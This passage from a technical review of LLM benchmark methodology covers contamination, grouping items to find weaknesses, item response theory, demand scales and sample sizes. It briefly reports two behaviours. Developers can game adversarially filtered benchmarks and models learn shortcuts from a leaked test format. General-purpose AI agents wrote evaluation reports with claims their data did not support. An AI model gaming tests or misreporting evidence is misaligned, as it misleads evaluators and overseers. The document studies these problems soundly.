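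Contrast sets and CheckList's invariance tests reduce this problem because they start from existing text. The evaluator can then estimate how much a fault matters by counting how often real requests contain the feature that triggers it. If a model fails 74% of the time on a construction, the fault affects about 0.04% of requests when the construction occurs in one request in 2,000, and 3.7% when it occurs in one in 20.

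In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 items correctly and their errors are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the 200 items that the first model failed, the first model scores zero and the second scores 80%, although they are equally good. A developer can therefore raise a model's rank on such a benchmark by changing which items it gets wrong, without reducing its number of errors.

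The solution is to write items without checking them against a model. Gardner and colleagues allow a few early trials to decide which phenomena to test, but writers can't use model outputs while writing the items. HANS avoids the problem differently, because its items target a shortcut and any model that doesn't use the shortcut can get them right. Items that one model failed are still useful for repairing that model. Bowman and Dahl accept that expert-written items can help diagnose particular failures, but consider them a poor basis for a broad benchmark because experts favour the phenomena they already study.

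Finally, developers may train on a published test, deliberately or by accident. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items built like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement was real, since BERT also improved on another researcher's items with different vocabulary and grammar. But when the added items included no passive sentences whose answer was "yes", BERT scored 0% on such sentences. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining passive items, whose answer was "no".

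Generating fresh versions from a published template protects against memorised answers but not against training on the template. Evaluators should therefore keep some whole templates private, as well as some individual items. If the public and private templates are equally difficult, a model that scores 95% on the public ones and 70% on the private ones has learned to answer the public templates much better than it has learned the ability they are meant to test. Evaluators can also watch for items that suddenly become easier, which is how testing organisations detect leaked exam questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, point out that such checks are impossible with only an overall score.

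## Grouping existing test items to find unknown weaknesses

An evaluator can write a controlled test only for a weakness that someone already suspects. To find others, the evaluator can sort the items a model has already answered into groups and look for groups with low scores. This usually requires no new answers from the model, but it requires the result for each item, which many evaluators discard.

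Choosing the groups is the hard part. A benchmark's own labels are a poor guide, because an item labelled "reasoning" may also require knowledge or careful reading. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, argue that scores often overstate ability because they mask the mix of skills a task demands. Researchers have tried grouping items by the steps in their solutions, by their place in a tree of capabilities, by which models fail them, and by the internal activations they produce in a model.

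### Skills named in written solutions

Two chemistry questions can take quite different steps to solve. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each test item and name the skill behind each step. For a question about sheet music, one skill was "treble clef recognition", which it also listed under broader names such as "symbol identification". Grouping items by broader names gives larger groups with more reliable scores, but locates a fault less precisely.

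The result is a set of skill slices, each containing every item whose solution uses a given skill. The researchers labelled about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and obtained 278 slices with at least 100 items each. Using many benchmarks directly helps diagnosis here, because a skill that is rare in one benchmark may have enough items across all twelve to form a slice. Pooling the benchmarks gave 51% more slices than treating each one separately.

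GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of one another. But Gemini scored about 18 points above the average of the other two on computing molar mass and about 19 points below it on applying constitutional law. Newer models have since replaced all three.

GPT-4o's solutions were sometimes wrong. In the sheet music example, it misread the notes but named the right skills. To check the labels, the researchers mixed them with unrelated skills and asked three models which were relevant. The models marked 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels as relevant, and people marked 95.7% of a smaller sample as relevant. The rate was about the same for items GPT-4o answered incorrectly. This is good evidence that the listed skills are relevant, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o listed every skill an item needs.

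A more serious error occurs when two skills often appear together. Suppose that 200 items require reading a chart and 150 of them also require long division. A model that gets 45 of the 50 chart-only items right, but only 60 of the other 150, scores 52.5% on the chart slice even though it reads charts well. Comparing its scores on the items without division (90%) and with division (40%) shows that division is the problem, provided the benchmark has enough items of both kinds.

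Moayeri and colleagues dealt with this by turning single steps into questions, such as "What are the notes?" They wrote 20 questions for each of 60 skills, asked each question five times and counted how often a model contradicted itself. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice scores (a correlation of −0.675). However, this test misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer all five times. Checking the answers against a key would catch them.

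### A tree of capabilities

Skill slices overlap, and nothing in the method determines how broad a reported weakness should be. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange the items in a tree instead, with the whole benchmark at the top and single items at the bottom. They build it in four steps:

1. A language model reads each item and its solution, and writes a phrase describing the skill required.
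2. A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into between two and ten groups, using whichever number gives the most compact and separate groups. It then divides each group in the same way until no useful split remains.
4. Working upwards from the items, a language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions below it.

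Each group is a node of the tree. To find weak nodes, the evaluator sets an accuracy threshold, such as 60%, and runs a statistical test at each node to see whether the model's accuracy is reliably below that threshold. A node counts as a weakness only if the test finds low accuracy both at that node and at each of its direct children with at least 20 items. Otherwise the search moves down to the children. The table gives a made-up example.

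| Node | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Reliably below 60%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry | 100 | 45 | 45% | Yes |
| Areas and volumes (part of geometry) | 50 | 32 | 64% | No |
| Trigonometry (part of geometry) | 50 | 13 | 26% | Yes |

Geometry as a whole is below the threshold, but areas and volumes are not, so the method reports only trigonometry. The researchers don't correct for the number of nodes they test, so some reported weaknesses will be false alarms.

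On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of items that required counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of items that required analysing geometric relationships using trigonometry.

The number of weak nodes is a poor measure of how weak a model is. When other researchers ran EvalTree on MATH for five small open models, they found 71 weaknesses in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and only four in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the five. The selection rule may explain this, because the search stops at a few broad nodes near the top if a model falls below the threshold almost everywhere.

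Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff prompts a language model to describe how 50 failed items differ from 50 successful ones. QualEval has a language model list about 20 capabilities and then assigns each item to two of them. On held-out items, models scored lower on the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those identified by the other two methods.

That comparison couldn't show whether a method missed anything, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. The researchers therefore invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. At most list lengths, EvalTree's list matched those ten better than the best list from either TextDiff or QualEval. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff used about 20 times as much language model time as EvalTree, and QualEval used about eight times as much.

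One of EvalTree's typical errors comes from placing each item in a single branch. A problem that needs both algebra and geometry counts towards only one of them, so a weakness in the other can go unnoticed.

A low score can also come from how answers are judged. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of requests about sensitive communication on which two small, older models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so GPT-4's lower ranking reflected the voting rather than a weakness in the model.

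### Items that the same models fail

Both of these methods rely on a language model to describe what an item requires. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) relies mainly on how models perform on the items. If two items have the same models passing them and the same models failing them, they may test the same thing, even if one is about biology and the other about programming.

The input is a table of 18 models' passes and fails on 2,664 items from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four leading models had failed, then clustered them into 25 groups by their rows of results, with a small contribution from their wording. GPT-5.4 named each group after reading five examples. Twelve of the models had results for only three benchmarks, which left more than half of the table empty, so Saban filled the gaps with each model's average.

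Such groups can shorten testing of a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17 models, and used a small sample of items to rank the groups from the left-out model's weakest to its strongest. Kendall's tau measures how well this ranking agrees with the one from all the items, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| How the items were chosen | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
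| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread across FailureScope's groups | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Spread across the six benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

If there are no ties, 0.81 means that the two rankings put about 90% of pairs of groups in the same order, compared with 67% for 0.34. The advantage is large with 50 items, but with 100, spreading the items across the benchmarks works about as well. It is also unclear how complete the 50-item profile is, because the method is supposed to take at least three items from each group, which would require 75 items for 25 groups.

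A bigger problem with the groups is that the scoring software probably misread the leading models' answers or ran their code incorrectly. All four leading models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions and 453 of the 500 problems from MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises. They are very unlikely to have lacked the knowledge. In one group of business questions, Claude Sonnet failed every item, while Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed only 52%.

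These 809 items make up 65% of those that Saban clustered. The 0.81 therefore shows that a small sample can reproduce a pattern of recorded failures, but many of those failures may be due to faulty items rather than the models. The method could still help find faulty items, since a group that strong models fail and weak models pass is a good place to look for marking errors.

FailureScope also can't isolate a weakness that only the new model has, because it groups test items using other models' results. For example, if every earlier model handled dates well, the date questions that Model B gets wrong would be spread over several groups.

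### Features inside the model

The methods so far sort the items a benchmark contains, so they can't reveal topics it leaves out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for both topics a model handles poorly and topics a benchmark omits by examining the model's internal activity as it processes text.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or concept, ideally responds to one idea, such as recipes or palindromes. Another language model labels each concept after reading texts that activate it. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has over 45,000 labelled concepts.

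Let sᵢ be how strongly item i activates a concept, averaged over the item's text, and let mᵢ be the model's mark on that item. The model's score for the concept on one benchmark is

concept score = Σᵢ (mᵢ × sᵢ) / Σᵢ sᵢ

Suppose three items activate the "palindrome" concept at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. Its ordinary accuracy is 67%, but its palindrome score is 0.2 / 1.0, or 20%, because it failed the item that was mostly about palindromes.

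To measure coverage, the researchers add up a concept's activation over the benchmark and divide by the average total for all concepts. A result of 1 means average coverage, and a result near 0 means the concept is missing. They average the results over benchmarks so a large benchmark counts no more than a small one.

A suite of ten benchmarks was missing 314 concepts, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". The method also found that the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-Bench had very little about compilers or computer security. This is plausible because none of the 12 software projects the benchmark draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

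Most gaps in a single benchmark are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't have to cover football, for example. An AI judge considered between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. Someone still has to decide which missing topics matter.

The evidence for weak topics is less convincing. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly only because it appears in hard items. Concept labels can also mislead. One of the weakest concepts was labelled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although Llama 3.1 8B can't process images. Text about photo editing triggered the concept.

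The researchers also compared their results for Llama with those of AutoDetect, a system in which AI agents write questions and mark the answers. AutoDetect had found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories, and the new method flagged 42 of them. But it also flagged all 73 of the other categories, or 115 of the 116 in total. A method that flagged every category would have matched all 43, so the agreement is almost no evidence that the weaknesses are real.

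The method requires access to a model's internals, or to another model's as a substitute. It can't find topics that the examined model has no concept for, and the worst gaps could be in those topics.

### Harmony: measuring how much an average hides

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 1, called Harmony, that helps readers who see only a benchmark's average judge whether a breakdown would be worthwhile. Harmony is high when the benchmark's groups are similar in size and the model does about equally well on each.

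Let wᵢ be group i's share of the items, aᵢ the model's accuracy on that group, and μ its overall accuracy. The first step gives each group a closeness score,

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

which is 1 if the group's accuracy equals the average and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The number b controls how fast it falls and depends on the typical spread between groups. The next step multiplies closeness by size and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

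pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

Harmony measures how evenly these shares are spread over the k groups:

Harmony = −(1 / log k) × Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Models A and B from the first example both scored 80% overall. Model A scored 80% in every group, which gives a Harmony of 0.82. Model B's group scores were 86%, 88% and 20%, which gives a Harmony of 0.09. A reader who saw these Harmony values beside the identical averages would know to ask for model B's scores by group.

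Model A scores the same on every group, but its Harmony is below 1 because the groups differ in size. A low Harmony could therefore mean uneven ability, an unbalanced benchmark or both.

High Harmony values can mislead too. Suppose a biology test has two equal halves, and a model scores 90% on microbiology and 50% on plant biology. Both halves are 20 points from the average, so they get equal shares and Harmony is exactly 1, as it always is with two groups of equal size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use these same two accuracies to illustrate an uninformative average, yet their formula gives them perfect Harmony. Reporting the lowest group score beside Harmony would avoid this problem.

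The researchers form the groups by comparing how a model distributes probability over possible words for each item, then clustering items with similar distributions. They tested this on benchmarks they had assembled from known subjects in known proportions, and the estimated Harmony closely followed the true values. But the groups can differ between models, so two models' Harmony values may not describe the same breakdown.

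The researchers applied Harmony to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology dominated over physics, chemistry and geography. When they removed items that were too similar to others, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but stayed about the same on those with high Harmony. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they removed up to half the items from the low-Harmony benchmarks and as few as 5% from the high-Harmony ones.

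Harmony sometimes changes when accuracy barely does. As two versions of the open model OLMo 2 trained on more text, their Harmony first dipped and then rose steadily, while their average accuracy improved only slightly. Harmony rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in Llama and Qwen.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs besides the items and the model's marks | Who forms and names the groups | Typical error |
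| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill slices | A written solution to each item | A language model does both | Blaming one skill for errors caused by another |
| EvalTree | A written solution to each item | Clustering forms them, a language model names them | Counting an item under only one of its skills |
| FailureScope | Results from many other models | Clustering forms them, a language model names them | Mistaking faulty marking for a shared weakness |
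| Competency gaps | A model's internal activations | An autoencoder forms them, a language model names them | Mistaking a topic that occurs in hard items for a weak one |

A language model names the groups in every case, and a fluent name can make a mixed group look coherent. For an earlier version of FailureScope, Saban used a second model to check whether sampled items fitted the names of their groups, and it judged that only 54.7% did. The share was 93.3% for groups about arithmetic but 30.0% for the parts of the largest group. GPT-4o's skill labels did much better on a similar check, probably because GPT-4o named the skills for one item at a time.

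**Stability.** Skill slices and EvalTree label the items without using any model's results, so an evaluator can use the same groups for every model and every release. FailureScope's groups can change whenever someone adds a model. They barely changed when Saban resampled the items, but that test kept the numerical description of each item fixed, and a rerun of the clustering gave 23 groups instead of 25. Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the items 100 times, and the concept scores hardly changed. When they used another model's autoencoder, the broad themes were similar but the individual concepts differed.

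EvalTree provides the most direct evidence that weaknesses found by grouping test items recur on new items. Zeng and colleagues identified weak nodes using one part of a benchmark, then assigned the remaining items to the same tree. Models generally scored below the threshold on the new items that fell under weak nodes. The same held when the weak nodes came from MATH and the new items came from CollegeMath, a separate benchmark.

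Moayeri and colleagues tested whether the models' relative strengths recur on new items by giving each item to whichever of the three models had been most accurate on other items that test the same skills. This raised accuracy by about 3 points over using a single model. On MMLU-Pro, which is text only, the gain was 3.5 to 6.8 points. Most of the items used to compare the models included images, so the models' relative strengths carried over to quite different material.

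The other two methods have weaker evidence on this point. FailureScope's main test used new models on the same items. In the competency gaps study, removing items linked to weak concepts raised the typical concept score, but removing items a model failed would tend to raise its scores whether or not the weakness was real.

A large suite can produce more groups than anyone has time to read, so evaluators may want an AI agent to analyze the results and write a report. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, tested this on 8.66 million evaluation records. In one case, a model's accuracy rose by only 0.36 points between releases, but 67 answers became right and 65 became wrong. Agents could find such patterns, but general-purpose ones often made claims that the records didn't support. A judge model with access to the relevant data gave the best general-purpose agent 1.97 for grounding its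 claims in evidence. The MADE system, which must tie every number to a logged calculation, got 5.80. Their readability scores differed by only 0.68 points, so a report can read well even when its claims are poorly supported.

An evaluator can guard against most of these errors by searching for weak groups in half the items and checking them in the other half. Reading some failed answers should then show whether the marking was at fault. If the weakness remains after both checks, the evaluator can finally write controlled items to test it. For GPT-4o mini, these could be pairs of geometry problems that differ only in whether the solution needs a sine or cosine. If the model does equally badly on both versions, its 49.1% has more to do with geometry than with trigonometry.

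## Estimating abilities from the difficulty and demands of items

GPT-4o mini's 49.1% accuracy on trigonometry problems could mean that the model is weak at trigonometry or that those problems are harder than the rest of the benchmark. An evaluator can't tell which from accuracy alone, even if the items are carefully grouped. The evaluator also needs an estimate of each item's difficulty, which can come from other models' results on the item or from a rating of what the item requires.

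### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse human tests. In a common version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Discrimination is how sharply that chance changes as ability rises. A model whose ability is 1 above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2. If a is negative, stronger models do worse on the item, which often means that the answer key is wrong.

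The analyst fits the curve to single items, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a similar curve to whole benchmarks. Software takes every model's score on every item and searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those scores most probable. An item that few models get right has a high estimated difficulty, and a model that gets such items right has a high estimated ability.

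Suppose a model scores 60% on history questions and 60% on law questions. The analyst has fitted each subject separately, setting the average model's ability to 0 in each. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the difficulty is 0 for all history items and 1 for all law items. If p is the model's score, rearranging the formula gives θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Subject | Difficulty of items | Score | Ability | Expected score on items of difficulty 0 |
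| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0 | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 60% | 1.41 | 80% |

The average model would get 50% on the history questions but only 27% on the law questions, so this model stands out much more in law.

The ability estimates only compare models with each other. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't show whether law questions are hard or all the models are bad at law. Factor analysis of whole benchmarks has the same limitation.

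### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

Many items require more than one skill. Multidimensional item response theory estimates several abilities for each model, but *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) notes that these are hard to interpret when there are only a few. One remedy is to specify in advance which skills each item requires, in a table that psychologists call a Q-matrix.

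| Item | Algebra | Geometry | Planning several steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve 3x + 5 = 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Find the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Find the side of a square whose area and perimeter are the same number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a model reliably solves items like the first two but fails items like the third, its most likely weakness is planning. The software applies the same logic to hundreds of items at once.

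*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2026) used this approach to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. Some abilities are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others are processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A language model listed the abilities each item requires and arranged the combined list in a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. A language model then filled in the table. Experts checked a random 10% of the original lists and of the final table, and corrected the whole dataset when they found a systematic error.

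The researchers then hid 10% of the items in a benchmark, estimated abilities from the rest, and predicted which hidden items each model would get right. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that an item the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUC was above 0.81 within a benchmark. When the abilities came from one benchmark and the hidden items from another, it was between 0.77 and 0.81, although the abstract gives an upper figure of 0.86.

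These results are less impressive than they look because the baselines were weak. Two of them, a model's overall accuracy and a single ability from item response theory, had an AUC of exactly 0.50. Nobody had estimated the hidden items' difficulty, so each baseline gave a model the same chance on every item and could not rank the items. A stronger baseline would predict each item from the average score of all 41 models on items with the same labels. If that did as well, the results would only reflect which skills are hard for all the models, and the individual profiles would add nothing.

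The estimates were least reliable for abilities with fewer than ten items. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten items in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, models ranked fairly similarly across benchmarks, with correlations above 0.5 for every pair. Some of that agreement must come from strong models being better at everything, so it is weak evidence that the method distinguishes between abilities.

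### Rating what each item demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) estimates an item's difficulty from its content, without using any model's results. It introduces 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more, with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

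On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. An item can rate high on one scale and low on another. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 50 items per scale. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

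To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the items selected for natural science right, and its ability was 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest of those items 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. Burden wants measures of capability to have this stability.

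The ratings can show when a model gets similar scores on two benchmarks for different reasons. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a science test, but GPQA demands less reasoning and more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A developer who treated both as reasoning scores might work on the wrong problem. The ratings also suggest that MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly measures whether a model can find the relevant details in a text.

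To test how well the ratings predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get the item right. One baseline made this prediction from the words in the question, and another was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the full text.

Classifiers fitted to the ratings had an average AUC of 0.84 on tasks in the training data, about the same as the trained Llama model. On new tasks their average was 0.81, against 0.79 for Llama and 0.74 for the word-based baseline. On entirely new benchmarks it fell to 0.75, while both baselines fell much further. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, fitting a classifier took about four seconds on a CPU, compared with about 300 hours on a GPU for Llama.

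These baselines are much stronger than those in the mathematics study, so the results are more convincing. But the classifier learned from the ratings and each model's marks, without using the 18 ability estimates. Its success is therefore good evidence that the ratings capture what makes items hard, but only indirect evidence that the ability profiles are right.

The scales also have too few hard items for current models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, covers 21 models and finds that at least one exceeds level 5 in every area. No item is rated above 5, so these ability estimates are extrapolations. They also depend on an assumption that success drops to zero at level 20, which Zhou and colleagues give half the total weight when fitting each curve. A profile built this way is little help in identifying where the strongest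 models fail.

### How abilities combine

Measuring one ability at a time can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, but only 1 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail an item that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because its ability in natural sciences is too low. Yet the method counts this as a failure in formal sciences, where the demand is higher, and leaves the item out when it estimates the model's ability in natural sciences.

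To avoid this error, an analyst has to decide how abilities combine. A compensatory model adds them, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A conjunctive model multiplies the probabilities of succeeding at each part, so success on the item requires every skill. The table shows both models applied to an item with difficulty 1 in both algebra and geometry.

| Model | Algebra ability | Geometry ability | Chance if compensatory | Chance if conjunctive |
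| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 3 | −1 | 50% | 10% |
| H | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| G after training in algebra | 4 | −1 | 73% | 11% |
| G after training in geometry | 3 | 0 | 73% | 24% |

If skills compensate for each other, model G's developer can train either one. If the item needs both, more algebra is almost useless.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, looked for these patterns with a benchmark called CrossEval. It has 100 prompts for each of seven skills, such as reasoning, coding and Spanish, and 100 for each of seven pairs of skills. GPT-4o graded the responses of 17 models, using examples that human experts had already graded.

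In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two separate skills differed by more than three points out of 100. Its score on the combination was below both separate scores in 38 of these cases. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, scored 66.2 on reasoning and 61.8 on image recognition, but 53.8 on prompts that needed both. In the other 20 cases, the combined score was between the two separate scores but closer to the lower one.

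The combined prompts may simply have been harder. Zhong and colleagues aimed for the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts in every set, but such labels don't put the sets on a common scale of difficulty. The fairest comparison uses the prompts that combine Spanish and reasoning, which are translations of the English reasoning prompts. The 17 models averaged only 1.6 points lower on these than on the English versions, while the overall gap between separate and combined skills was 7 points. The judge also matters. When Claude graded the responses, combined scores clustered slightly above the score for the weaker skill instead of slightly below it.

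The evidence that combined scores stay close to the weaker skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fall below both skills. Staying close to the weaker skill is enough to count against a compensatory model, because no combined score came close to the stronger skill. The researchers also wrote instructions that improved one skill at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, one set of instructions raised image recognition, its weaker skill, by 3.7 points and the combined score for image recognition and reasoning by 4.6, even though reasoning got slightly worse. Another set raised reasoning by 2.9 points but lowered image recognition by 1.0 and the combined score by 3.5. This evidence is modest because the researchers tested the instructions on only two models and refined them using CrossEval itself.

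An analyst who fitted a compensatory model to tasks like these would overestimate how well models with uneven skills perform, and might advise model G's developer to work on algebra. Some items allow compensation, though, as when a model knows the distance between two villages and doesn't need to calculate it from a map. The network that Zhang and colleagues used could in principle learn either pattern, because it requires only that more ability never lowers the chance of success. Whatever the method, the analyst should check its predictions separately on items that combine a model's strongest and weakest skills, where the two patterns differ most.

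### Doubts about the estimates

**The population of models.** Item response theory works well for people partly because human abilities change slowly. The ADeLe Team, which develops the demand scales, points out that the ability scale item response theory produces for AI can shift every few months as new models and benchmarks appear. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates item difficulties from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and warns that these estimates may not hold for larger models.

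The demand scales avoid this problem because each profile uses only one model's results. But they still draw on human testing, since each level is meant to be about ten times as rare among people as the one below. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb, and a task that few people can do may be easy for a model. Burden illustrates the general problem with a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read.

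A school exam may have many thousands of test-takers, while an AI study has tens or hundreds of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes estimates of item difficulty much less precise. It proposes using the probability a model gives to each answer, when available, because this carries more information than a right-or-wrong mark.

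In the mathematics study, 41 models answering the 500 items of MATH500 produce 20,500 marks, while the network that makes the predictions has about 400,000 adjustable weights, in addition to the abilities and difficulties. Testing on hidden items protects against predictions that only fit the data by chance, but other values for the 35 abilities could still predict equally well. For example, if the items that need algebra are exactly those that need planning, no amount of data can separate the two abilities. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) notes that existing psychometric methods lack strict guarantees that the estimates are unique. It offers a method that has these guarantees and also uses the length of a language model's written reasoning.

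When a model labels the items, it may leave out a skill that an item needs, and the software will then attribute failures on that item to the skills that are listed. Expert checks on 10% of the labels can find systematic mistakes but will miss most isolated ones. GPT-4o rated the items for the demand scales, was one of the 15 models tested, and helped to grade the answers. Ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave similarly accurate predictions, which is some reassurance. However, the researchers removed about 12% of the items because two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, and the scales may work less well on items like those.

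Calling a number "critical thinking" doesn't make it a measure of critical thinking. Burden discusses this as the fallacy of reification, treating an abstract idea as a concrete thing. He accepts that science needs unobservable quantities, but wants evidence that people agree on what each one means and that it predicts future results. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues criticise factor analysis because researchers have to work out afterwards what the factors are. They define their own scales before collecting results, which makes the names easier to challenge.

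A different set of scales might predict just as well, so good predictions don't prove that the scales' names are right. The 2026 paper reports that two alternative classifications predicted less well, but the ADeLe Team later wrote that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" if evaluators build predictive models and select the scales that matter.

A more direct test is to rewrite items so that only one demand changes. If a model has an estimated ability of 2 in quantitative reasoning and fails items at level 4, its score should rise sharply when those items are rewritten with simpler numbers that lower the demand to level 1. If the score hardly moves, the model's weakness is probably something other than quantitative reasoning.

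## Deciding how many items a claim of weakness needs

A model that scores 45% on one group of items and 60% elsewhere may have a weakness, or the gap may be due to chance because the group is small. The number of items limits every method of diagnosis. The main drawback of breadth is that it leaves fewer items per group, since each extra group, and each metric that needs another run, must share the same budget.

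### What each split costs

Suppose a group's items are a random draw from all the questions someone could have asked on the topic. If the model gets a share p of n items right, the typical distance between that share and its true accuracy on the topic is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At 60% accuracy, that is about 3 points with 1,000 items and about 14 points with 50.

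Telling two groups apart takes more items, because both scores are uncertain. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

items, where p and q are the true accuracies. Detecting 60% against 70% takes about 350 items per group, and detecting 60% against 65% takes about 1,470. Comparing one group with a fixed standard is cheaper. If the standard is 70% and the true accuracy is 60%, about 170 items are enough.

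The table divides 1,000 items equally among groups, for a model with an accuracy of about 60%.

| Groups | Items per group | 95% margin | Gap between two groups that a test detects 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 points | |
| 5 | 200 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 points | 19 points |
| 20 | 50 | 14 points | 27 points |
| 40 | 25 | 19 points | 39 points |

Model B's 20% on 100 date questions was so far below its other scores that 100 items were plenty. Most real weaknesses are smaller.

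An evaluator can compute some metrics, such as calibration and toxicity, from answers the model has already given. But if the evaluator asks each item three times, in its original form, with typos and in another dialect, 1,000 answers cover only 333 items, or about 17 in each of 20 groups.

The standard error formula is also unreliable for small groups. If a model fails all five items in a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model always fails. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 43%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and found that with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. Small groups are common in practice. For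 example, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

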